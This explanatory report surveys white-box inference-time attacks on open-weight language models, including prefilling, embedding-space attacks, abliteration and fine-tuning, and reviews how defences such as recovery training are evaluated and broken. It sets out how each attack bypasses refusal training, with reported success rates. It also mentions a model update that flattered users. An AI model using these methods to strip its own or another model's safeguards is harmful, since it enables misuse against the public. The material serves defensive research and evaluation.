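# Can Safety Training Survive White-Box Inference-Time Attacks on Released Model Weights?

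## What can an attacker do once the weights are on their own machine?

A large language model consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers set during training that determine what text the model produces. Developers keep the weights of a closed-weight model on their own servers, and users send text to the model and get text back. Developers publish the weights of an open-weight model, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own hardware. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and OpenAI's gpt-oss are open-weight models.

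Developers usually train such models to refuse requests for help with things like making weapons or breaking into computers. Someone using a closed-weight model is mostly limited to rewording the request to get around this training, but someone who has downloaded the weights controls every step of running the model. Without training the model further, they can write the start of its answer, feed it inputs that don't correspond to any word, or change its internal calculations partway through. These are white-box inference-time attacks. "White-box" means the attacker can see and use everything inside the model, and "inference" means running a model as opposed to training it.

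Open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on a common index of capability and measured how much earlier a publicly available closed model had first reached each open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap seems to be somewhat wider in hacking ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, put it at four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the summer of 2026. In October Barry reached a similar figure for the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Models this far behind can still do damage. According to *Open-weight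 models*, Epoch AI's running list of its findings, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before the fixes had reached users, at roughly 1,000 dollars per exploit.

### How a model produces an answer

Software first splits the request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A table in the weights then maps each token to an embedding, a vector of typically several thousand numbers. After that, the model works only with vectors.

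A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward part (or MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector it reads. Each adds its output to it, so that for any one token

$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + \text{attention}^{(\ell)} + \text{MLP}^{(\ell)}$$

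where $h^{(0)}$ is the embedding and $h^{(\ell)}$ is the vector after layer $\ell$. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and they call the vectors inside the network its activations.

After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the latest token into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, write the result as

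$$P_M(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This is the probability that model $M$ gives to $y_t$ as the next token of its answer, given the request $x$ and the answer so far, $y_{<t}$. The software draws a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer.

The weights fix the probabilities for a given input, but ordinary software supplies that input, passes the vectors from layer to layer and picks the tokens. The person running the model can rewrite that software. The formula also doesn't depend on who wrote $y_{<t}$, so the model computes the same probabilities whether it generated those tokens or somebody typed them in.

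Because sampling is random, the same request can get a refusal on one run and an answer on the next. When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some hacking tasks, AISI got past the refusals just by asking again a few times.

### What safety training changes

A model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, some of it about dangerous subjects. Safety training usually comes later, as part of what the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls post-training, the techniques developers use after a model's initial training.

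*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes standard safety training as training the model to refuse harmful requests. Developers train the model either to copy example refusals or to prefer a refusal over a harmful answer. Both methods adjust the same weights that hold the model's other abilities, and neither adds a separate part that checks requests. After this training, when the model receives a harmful request, tokens that open a refusal become very likely and tokens that open a helpful answer become very unlikely.

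The underlying knowledge generally stays in the model. Kuo and colleagues point out that attackers often retrain a model to remove its refusals, without needing to teach it anything harmful. Some developers of defences therefore try to do more than make the model refuse. Some train it to produce nonsense when its activations start to resemble those of a harmful answer. Others attempt unlearning, training meant to remove the hazardous knowledge itself. The term "safety training" covers all of these.

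### Why filters drop out

Companies that serve closed-weight models supplement safety training with other safeguards. They run classifiers, which are separate programs that read each request and answer and block the harmful ones. They also monitor accounts and ban users. These safeguards work because the company controls the software that serves the model. A classifier runs only when that software calls it, and someone running the model at home can delete the call or never write it.

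Some developers publish filters along with the weights. AISI's 2025 overview, *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, separates safeguards built into the model from the "scaffolding" released beside it, and states that users can trivially disable the scaffolding. AISI still recommends scaffolding because it protects against accidents and unsophisticated misusers, and gives honest developers something to build into their products.

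A developer also cannot repair or withdraw an open-weight model after release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI products. In 2025 outside testers found that an update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Any protection such a model has against a determined misuser must therefore be in the weights at release.

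### Three places to intervene

The earliest point where an attacker can intervene is the input. A user of a closed-weight model can send only text, which the model converts into vectors from its embedding table. An attacker with the weights can skip the table and supply any vector. In an embedding-space attack, the attacker repeatedly adjusts some of the input vectors in whatever direction makes a harmful answer more probable. Because vectors vary continuously, the attacker can calculate how a tiny change in each number would affect the answer, which nobody can do directly with whole words. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) attached a few extra vectors to an unchanged request and adjusted those vectors while keeping the weights frozen.

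An attacker can also use an activation attack, which changes the model's internal vectors while it runs. This is possible because the attacker's own software passes the residual stream from one layer to the next and can overwrite it between layers. The best-known version relies on a refusal direction, which an attacker finds by averaging the activations for harmful requests and subtracting the average for harmless ones. Removing the part of the residual stream that lies along that direction tends to remove the refusals too, and people who do this call it abliteration.

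The last opening is the answer itself. In prefilling, the attacker writes the first $k$ tokens of the answer, which Struppek and colleagues denote $\hat{y}_{1:k}$, and lets the model carry on from there:

$$y_{k+1} \sim P_M(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k})$$

An attacker can write the opening words of the model's reply, a technique called prefilling, without changing the request, the weights or the activations. If those words agree to help, the model continues a reply that is already past the point where it would normally refuse. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports tests for the research organisation FAR.AI in which prefilling raised that model's rate of harmful help from 0.3% to as much as 99.4%.

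### Fine-tuning, and where abliteration sits

Besides attacking an open-weight model at inference time, an attacker can fine-tune it, which means training the weights further on examples of the attacker's choosing. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at best make the process difficult. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* also notes that even when a model's safeguards withstand thousands of training steps, an attack on that scale may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

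Inference-time attacks matter even when an attacker can fine-tune the model, for two reasons. First, they often take even fewer resources than fine-tuning, since prefilling needs no training data and about as much compute as an ordinary query. A defence that makes fine-tuning harder therefore achieves little if the attacker doesn't need to fine-tune. Second, researchers can learn more from them about what safety training did. Fine-tuning on harmful material can teach a model new things, so the knowledge in a harmful answer may have come from the fine-tuning or from the original model. When the weights stay fixed and the attacker supplies only a few words of agreement, any detailed knowledge in the answer must already have been in the model.

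Abliteration has features of both kinds of attack. The original procedure, which Arditi and colleagues published in 2024, removes the refusal direction from the activations each time the model runs. An attacker can get the same effect by editing the weights once so that no layer can write along that direction. Kuo and colleagues applied a version of this edit to one layer at a time. The attacker can run the edited weights in ordinary software and share them. Struppek and colleagues used an already public abliterated version of Google's Gemma 3 to write most of their prefills. It makes sense to class both forms of abliteration as inference-time attacks, because the weight edit removes the same component as the run-time form and involves no gradient training (the step-by-step adjustment of weights used in fine-tuning).

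| Attack | What the attacker changes | Are the weights altered? | Are the weights trained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding-space attack | Input vectors | No | No |
| Abliteration at run time | Activations | No | No |
| Abliteration written into the weights | Weights that write to the residual stream | Yes, once | No |
| Prefilling | First tokens of the answer | No | No |
| Fine-tuning | Some or all weights | Yes, over many steps | Yes |

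### What it would mean for safety training to survive

A defence can "survive" these attacks in three quite different senses, and published claims do not always make clear which one they intend.

Absolute survival means that no inference-time attack ever works. Failed attacks can't prove it, because someone may still think of a better one. The standard is demanding because nobody can ban the attacker, who can try as often as they like, combine methods and keep only the best result. Struppek and colleagues tried 23 kinds of prefill in five variants each, and one of their measures reflects this freedom by counting the defence as beaten on a request if any of the 115 attempts produced strongly helpful harmful content.

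A defence survives within a budget if no attack that stays inside a stated limit works. The limit may apply to computing time, the number of attempts or the size of the change the attacker makes to the model's vectors. In the last case, the defence covers every change $\delta$ with $\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. A limit on computing time is realistic because computing costs money. A perturbation budget is harder to interpret because nothing on the attacker's own machine enforces it. Schwinn and colleagues, for example, set no limit on the size of their vectors because they wanted to see the model's worst behaviour. A perturbation budget therefore protects anyone only if larger changes also hurt the attacker, for example by wrecking the model's output.

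Safety training survives by degradation when an attack gets past the refusal but the answer is wrong, garbled or too vague to use. If the concern is a weapon, such an answer could be as good as a refusal. Counting refusals can't show this kind of survival, so researchers have to measure how useful the answers are. In one of their measures, Schwinn and colleagues (2024) counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no stock refusal phrases. They warned that this could score harmless or nonsensical text as harmful, and added a separate measure of toxicity. Struppek and colleagues had one of their two judging models rate from 0 to 5 how much each answer would help someone do harm, and counted only ratings of 4 or more.

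Attacking a model somewhat reduces the quality of its output. When Kuo and colleagues abliterated their models, they had to balance the strength of the edit against the coherence of the text. But an attacker can try many strengths and keep the one that does the least damage.

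## How is a claim to withstand white-box attack tested?

Developers usually test a defence by attacking the defended model themselves and reporting how often they succeed. A low success rate can mean either that the defence is strong or that the attack was weak. Researchers therefore want defences tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can study its defence for as long as they like, so a test with a less informed attacker would understate the risk.

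Attacking is also easier than defending. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack refutes a defence, while the developer has to show that no attack can work. Failed attacks can't prove that, so how hard people tried to break the defence matters a lot.

### Lessons from image classifiers

Researchers learned this mostly from neural networks that label pictures. A change too small for a person to notice can make such a network mislabel a picture, and an attacker who has the weights can calculate which change to make. The attacker defines a loss $L$, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, and works out its gradient, which shows how $L$ would respond to a small change in each pixel. Then they move the pixels a little in the direction that raises $L$, and repeat:

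$$x_{i+1} = \text{Proj}\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \text{normalize}(\nabla_{x_i} L(x_i, y))\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the picture after $i$ steps, $y$ is its correct label and $\alpha$ is the step size. Proj moves the picture back within the perturbation budget if it has strayed too far from the original. Embedding-space attacks on language models apply the same kind of step to input vectors instead of pixels.

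The method needs a useful gradient, and a defence can spoil the gradient without making the network harder to fool. Defensive distillation, which trains a network on the output probabilities of an earlier one, did this. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) reported that it cut attackers' success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on one dataset. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that distillation had greatly enlarged the scores that the network converts into probabilities. The probabilities were therefore almost exactly 0 or 1, and the gradient nearly vanished. They scaled the scores down, made two other minor changes to a standard attack, and succeeded on 96.4% of images. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, then reached 100% with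 three new attacks.

Researchers broke many other defences in the next few years. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, broke ten methods of detecting altered pictures by choosing a suitable loss for each. Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences from a leading 2018 conference and found that seven relied on obscured gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, reduced the accuracy of two more defended networks to 0% with existing techniques. Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked pictures, did hold up to some extent. One network trained this way still labelled 47% of pictures correctly when the attacker stayed within the budget.

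By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test, but developers had often reused an attack designed for an earlier defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around all thirteen defences they examined, using only well-known tools. One of these, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the picture switch different outputs on and off, so the loss jumps so much that its gradient at any one point is useless. The developers claimed 50.0% accuracy under attack for their best version. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points near the picture, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

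Athalye and colleagues list several signs that a defence did well because the attack was weak. Random guessing may find successes that a gradient-based attack misses, or an attacker who ignores the weights may do better than one who uses them. A third sign is that the attack sometimes fails even with no limit on the size of the change, since an attacker with that much freedom can replace the whole picture. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, noticed this third sign in the published results for a language-model defence, and they raised the attack's success on one model from 9.6% to 100% with a few changes.

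### Adaptive attacks on language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that language-model defences were being tested less well than image-model defences had been a decade earlier. Most developers tried fixed lists of old attack prompts or ran generic attacks with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences with methods tuned to each one and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

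One study used four kinds of attack. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a second language model proposes prompts, receives a score for each and learns to write better ones. In the search attack, a language model rewrites the most promising prompts found so far. The human attack was a competition with over 500 participants. The gradient attack uses the target model's weights to work out which tokens in the prompt to swap.

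In all four attacks, the attacker ends up submitting ordinary text. Only the gradient attack uses the model's internals, and Nasr and colleagues used it against a single defence, a protective prompt called RPO. They didn't prefill answers, optimise free vectors or edit activations. Their success rates are therefore best read as a minimum for what an attacker with the weights could achieve.

Nine of the 12 defences were protective prompts, filters or hidden checks, which a person running an open-weight model could leave out. The other three change the weights. One of them, circuit breakers, trains a model to break down when it starts to produce harmful content, and the reinforcement-learning attack beat it on 100% of the harmful requests tested.

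Automated attacks alone would have made some defences look better than they were. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack attempted, while the search attack succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, because many people worked on each scenario and the search had only one run.

### Counting successes

An attack success rate (ASR) means little without the number of attempts allowed per request. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) distinguishes ASR@1, where the attacker gets one attempt per request, from ASR@N, where the attack counts as successful if any of $N$ attempts works. ASR@N is cumulative, so it cannot fall as $N$ grows.

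Attackers often have several strategies as well as several attempts. In their prefilling study, Struppek and colleagues set $S(r,a) = 1$ if strategy $a$ gets a harmful answer to request $r$ with any of its five variants, and $0$ otherwise. They then report two rates over the set of requests $R$:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{best}} = \max_a \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r} S(r,a) \qquad \text{ASR}_{\text{any}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r} \max_a S(r,a)$$

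The best-strategy rate is the success rate of an attacker who picks one strategy and uses it on every request, while the any-success rate is that of an attacker who tries every strategy on each request. If one strategy works on half of the requests and another works on the other half, the best-strategy rate is 50% and the any-success rate is 100%.

Even a low chance per attempt adds up quickly. Suppose an attack works 15% of the time. It fails with probability 0.85, so if 20 attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is

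$$1 - 0.85^{20} \approx 0.96$$

The calculation is invalid if the attempts don't differ. Software that always picks the most probable next token will answer the same input the same way all twenty times. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) notes that the variety has to come from randomness in the prompt, the model or its defence, and recommends checking how many of the $N$ answers are distinct.

It also fails if 15% is an average over requests that vary widely in difficulty. If the attack works 30% of the time on half of the requests and never on the rest, the average is still 15%, but 20 attempts break only about 50% of the requests. If it always works on 15% of them and never on the others, the rate stays at 15% however often the attacker tries. A cumulative rate can't be reliably calculated from a single-attempt average, so *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk* treats the chance of success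 as an unknown quantity to estimate from repeated attempts.

For open-weight models the cumulative rate usually matters more, because nobody limits the attacker's retries. The attacker can also get fresh attempts by making the sampling more random or varying the attack, and pays only for computing time. They still have to recognise the good answer among the bad ones, which may be hard without the expertise they are asking for.

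### Judging the answers

Researchers rarely read thousands of answers themselves, so they usually have another model judge which ones are harmful. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested several such judges. A purpose-built classifier flagged 97.4% of the harmful answers (a recall of 0.974), but about one in six of its flags was wrong (a precision of 0.835). Three general chat models had recall between 0.06 and 0.65. The same answers could therefore produce a high or low attack success rate, depending on the judge.

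False alarms distort results more when the attacker gets many attempts. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers will flag at least one in a batch of 20 about a third of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) adjusted several attacks' success rates for the judge's precision, and in one comparison an attack that relied on repeated sampling fell from first place to last.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) shows how much the measured success rate depends on the definition of success. The researchers sent unchanged harmful requests to a model several times each. Checking only for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 100%, grading by a model gave 50%, and the researchers' own informal reading gave about 42%.

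An attack that learns from a judge's scores can also learn to exploit the judge. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the goal was to make a model print a chosen phrase, but the attacker learned to earn a high score by repeating a string many times, which did not really test the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked all their reported attacks by hand to rule out such cases.

Judging whether a model complied, even perfectly, doesn't establish whether its answer is correct. Struppek and colleagues partly address this by rating helpfulness, using the lower of two judges' scores, but a judge can't confirm that a laboratory procedure works just by reading it. The WMDP benchmark measures correctness with multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons, but choosing among four options is much easier than writing usable instructions.

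Researchers also need to know how often a model gives harmful answers without the attack. Struppek and colleagues sent each request 115 times without a prefill, the same number of attempts as in their prefilling attacks. DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of these requests, so prefilling could explain only a small part of its score under attack. To judge a defence, researchers need to run the same attack on the undefended model. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, the search attack hijacked an agent running on GPT-5 Mini 75% of the time both with and without a filter called PromptGuard.

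### Small changes that overturned published claims

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025) re-tested two defences whose developers claimed they resist fine-tuning. RepNoise trains a model so that its activations on harmful material resemble random noise. TAR tries to remove weapons knowledge from the model, then trains it against simulated fine-tuning attacks. Qi and colleagues used only the kinds of attack that each defence's developers claimed it could withstand.

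A retest of RepNoise used the original model, code and settings, and changed only the order of the attacker's training data, which was shuffled at random. Each attack was run five times. At two of the three learning rates (which set the size of each training step), the most successful run made the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one.

Rerunning the attacks on TAR had a similar effect. Before the attacks, the defended model scored about 25% on the biology part of WMDP, which is what guessing would give. Its developers had reported that two attacks failed and a third partly worked. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, and the best result for each was above 60%, close to the model's score before TAR. The originally reported scores fell within the range of these runs, so the developers had probably had unlucky runs.

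Qi and colleagues also worked out why some attacks on TAR failed. The first few training steps produced very large gradients, which seem to have damaged the model too badly for it to relearn anything. When they raised the learning rate more gradually at the start and lowered it later, the attack succeeded consistently. Much as in the image work, the defence had mainly made the attacker's optimiser unstable.

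Qi and colleagues also raised the score of an early version of TAR above 45% without any further training. The standard test checked which of the four answer letters the model gave the highest probability. They instead put the questions in the model's usual chat format and had people or GPT-4o read its full replies. A later version fixed this weakness but became overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

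TAR's developers reported an average over 28 attacks, which hid another failure. Most of the attacks were variations on the same method. Two used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights, and these largely broke the defence even in the developers' own tests. An attacker would choose LoRA every time, so the average is a poor measure of security.

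Later researchers have broadened the tests. *TamperTest* follows a model's behaviour throughout fine-tuning instead of checking only before and after. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* tests three open-weight models against tampering that involves no training.

### A checklist for reading the results

- **Attack:** Did the attackers adapt their method to this defence, and did someone other than its developers try?
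- **Access:** Did they use only text, or also prefilling, free vectors or edited activations? Resistance to one doesn't imply resistance to the others.
- **Limits:** Did the test cap the size of the change or the computing time, and would anything enforce that cap on the attacker's machine?
- **Attempts:** How many tries did each request get, and is the figure an average, a best-strategy rate or an any-success rate?
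- **Comparison:** How did the model do without the attack over the same number of tries, and how did an undefended model do under the same attack?
- **Answers:** Did the judge look for missing refusals, compliance or useful content, and did anyone check its decisions or the accuracy of the answers?

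## Does training a model to recover from a harmful start stop prefilling?

Prefilling works because safety training mostly changes how a model begins its answer. When an attacker writes the beginning, the model carries on much as it would have without the training. Developers can train the model to break off and refuse even after a harmful answer has started. This makes short prefills far less effective, but the protection weakens as the prefill gets longer.

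### Shallow alignment

Suppose $x$ is a harmful request and $h$ is a harmful answer whose first token is $h_1$. The probability that the model writes the whole answer is a product:

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Say safety training has pushed the first factor down to 0.001 but left the second at 0.9. The model then gives the harmful answer with probability 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009, or less than once in a thousand tries, and looks safe in an ordinary test. An attacker who types $h_1$ removes the first factor, and the remaining probability is 0.9. (A real answer can be worded in many ways, so it's best to think of $h$ as any harmful answer with that opening.)

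Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, called this problem shallow safety alignment. They looked for it in two early open-weight models, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, by comparing each safety-trained model with its base model, the version that comes out of pretraining. They gave both versions the same harmful answers and measured, at each token, how much their predictions for the next one differed. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models predict exactly the same thing:

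$$D_k = \sum_{y} P_{\text{trained}}(y \mid x, h_{<k}) \log \frac{P_{\text{trained}}(y \mid x, h_{<k})}{P_{\text{base}}(y \mid x, h_{<k})}$$

The divergence between the safety-trained model and a model with no safety training was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Deep into a harmful answer, the two models predicted nearly the same text.

In a second experiment, Qi and colleagues did the opposite and started the models' answers with a refusal. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests, the base version of Llama-2-7B normally gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When its answers started with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure dropped to 2.1%. For the base version of Gemma-7B, it dropped from 85.4% to 1.0%. These models had not been trained to refuse, but they had evidently learned from ordinary text that someone who starts by refusing a request rarely goes on to fulfil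 it. Safety training can therefore get good results just by making such openings likely. The safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the same requests.

Ordinary training does little to teach a model to recover from a harmful start. People who write example refusals don't start with half a harmful answer. Reinforcement learning scores answers the model wrote itself, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful start to be penalised for.

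*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) and *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) both find a further, mathematical reason in the gradients. When a model learns to copy a refusal, its loss at each token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the correct token. The derivative of this loss with respect to that token's score is $p - 1$. This is −0.99 if the model gives the first token of the refusal a probability of 0.01, but only −0.05 if the refusal is under way and the next token already has a probability of 0.95. Training therefore changes the model's predictions a lot for the opening of the refusal and very little for the rest.

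Lyu and colleagues prove that later predictions stay close to the base model's throughout training if the base model is nearly certain of each later token and the training steps are small enough. Real models are less certain. In the two Llama models they measured, the probability of each token rose sharply after the first few tokens but levelled off at around 0.5. The proof therefore describes a tendency, and training does have some effect on later tokens.

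### Training on harmful starts

Qi and colleagues proposed a direct remedy, which they called safety recovery examples. Each example combines a harmful request $x$, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$, and a refusal $r$. The harmful answer simply stops, in mid-sentence if necessary, and the refusal begins. The text reads oddly, which is partly why such examples don't turn up in normal training data. The model learns by minimising

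$$\alpha \, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log P_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log P_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

The first term rewards refusing after a harmful start. The second uses harmless requests $x'$ paired with the model's own earlier answers $y'$ to keep the model's behaviour from changing elsewhere. The weight $\alpha$ was 0.2. Half the time $k$ was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100.

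With only 256 safety examples, this further training of Llama-2-7B-Chat had a large effect:

| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefill of 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

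The model stayed about as useful after the training. Judges preferred its answers to those of a fixed reference model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8% before.

GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) uses the model's gradients to find a string of tokens that, when added to the end of a request, makes an agreeable opening more likely. It still succeeded on nearly a fifth of requests. One likely reason is that GCG searches for a new string against the model it is attacking, whereas the prefills were fixed text. The prefills were also at most 40 tokens long, well within the range of lengths used in training. By the standards of adaptive testing, the low prefilling rates show that the training worked against the kind of attack it was designed for, but they are weak evidence about how it would hold up against an attacker who looks for a different one.

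Developers of other defences have since adopted the idea. In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (November 2026) trained a model to withstand abliteration, and one of the four terms in their training objective was for refusing after an agreeable opening.

### Longer starts, and starts in other places

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested recovery training with much longer prefills. They fine-tuned a GPT model to comply with harmful requests, and it wrote answers averaging over 3,500 tokens. They prefilled other models with the first part of each answer and checked the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases.

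After 500 prefilled tokens, models with recovery training refused only about 40% of the time on average. Gemma-2-9B did better, refusing 47% to 61% of the time on four sets of requests, compared with at most 1.3% without recovery training. So the training carried over to prefills five times as long as the longest that Qi and colleagues had used. But an attacker with unlimited retries will soon succeed against a model that complies about half the time.

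The training was also easy to undo by accident. People routinely customise open-weight models by fine-tuning them on harmless instructions, and 50 steps of this cut the model's refusal rate after a 100-token prefill from 90% to 10%.

Lyu and colleagues repeated recovery training on Llama-2-7B-Chat with harmful starts of exactly 50 tokens. Prefills of 25 tokens then succeeded 3.8% of the time, and prefills of 100 tokens succeeded 20.9% of the time. Without the harmful starts in training, the rates were 75.3% and 84.3%.

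They also cut off a genuine refusal at a random point and inserted a piece of a harmful answer there, instead of putting the harmful text at the beginning. The retrained model had learned to recover only from harmful openings, and this attack succeeded between 18.4% and 34.3% of the time, depending on the length of the insertion. Starting with a refusal was evidently not enough to keep the model refusing.

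Training on such insertions cut the insertion attack's success rate to between 2.7% and 5.9%. It did no better than ordinary recovery training against plain prefills, which still succeeded 21.2% of the time at 100 tokens. Each kind of training mainly protected the model against the starts it included, and an attacker can choose from many starts.

Defences built for other purposes give uneven protection against prefilling. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training method aimed at attacks through the prompt. It reduced the average success of short prefills across five models from 49.6% to 21.7%, but on Llama3-8B prefilling still worked at least 83.5% of the time. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes tests in which researchers made a model commit to refusing and then prefilled part of a harmful reply. A trained Llama model resisted short prefills well, but became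 gradually less resistant as they got longer. A trained Qwen3 model was no safer than an untrained one. The paper claims protection only against attackers who control the user's messages, not against people running the model themselves.

### Checks that run alongside the model

Zhang and colleagues proposed their own remedy, which uses the markers that chat software inserts to show where the model's turn begins. Safety-trained models have learned to decide at these markers whether to refuse, so inserting one again in the middle of a harmful answer often makes the model refuse. In a more reliable version, a small classifier reads the model's activations at the inserted marker and stops the answer if they indicate harm. It caught nearly 100% of harmful answers, even after 2,500 prefilled tokens, and rarely stopped harmless ones.

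A year later, in *J-Anchor*, Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) measured how strongly a model's activations pointed towards words of refusal, and towards words such as "illegal" or "dangerous", as it read a prefill. Both signals weakened as the prefill went on. By the end, the refusal signal had fallen to its level in a harmless conversation, but the harmfulness signal was still detectable. Their defence measures both signals just before the answer starts, then adds the missing refusal signal back into the residual stream at each later token. With this defence, 500-token prefills succeeded at most 2.5% of the time on three recent small models, but 11.5% of the time on a fourth, Qwen3-8B.

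Both defences rely on extra steps in the software that runs the model, so anyone running it on their own hardware can leave them out, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The more useful finding for open-weight models is that a model can still detect harm long after it has stopped refusing. Training might be able to make that detection lead to refusal more reliably, but neither defence tries this because both leave the weights unchanged.

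### Prefilling fifty released models

The tests of recovery training involved a handful of mostly small models, but Struppek and colleagues ran their 23 prefilling strategies on 50 open-weight models from six developers. They used 179 unambiguously harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tested the models as released and did not determine which had received recovery training, so their results show how well developers' methods work in practice rather than how well recovery training could work.

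On most of the large recent models, at least one strategy worked for almost every request. Among the six highlighted models, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next Thinking had the lowest rate, with at least one strategy working on 75% of requests. An attacker using only the single best strategy would have succeeded on 74% of requests with GLM-4.7 and on over 90% with several others, including Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1.

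Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones from the same family, and in the Qwen3-2507 Thinking family they were less resistant. This fits the idea that resistance depends on how developers train a model rather than on how capable it is.

The attack's success depended heavily on the choice of prefill. Across the six highlighted models, a generic phrase of agreement worked on 19.6% of requests on average, agreement that mentioned the topic of the request worked on 47.1%, and the most successful strategy worked on 73.7%. Many tests of defences use only simple agreement or the opening of a harmful answer, so they may overstate how safe a model is.

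### Models that reason before answering

Many recent models write out their reasoning before the final answer, in a separate part of the output often called a channel. A model could use this reasoning to detect a problem with a prefill, but an attacker can write the reasoning too, because it consists of tokens like any others.

When Struppek and colleagues prefilled the reasoning channel of the 120-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-OSS, their any-success rate was only 25%. The model usually noted that the request was not allowed and then refused. When they left the reasoning channel empty and prefilled the final answer instead, the rate was at least 99%. Most of the model's resistance seems to come from reasoning about the request before answering, and an attacker running the model on their own machine can skip that step.

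Three other reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, tended to put detailed harmful instructions in their reasoning and then refuse in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues counted these as successful attacks, because someone running the model can read its reasoning.

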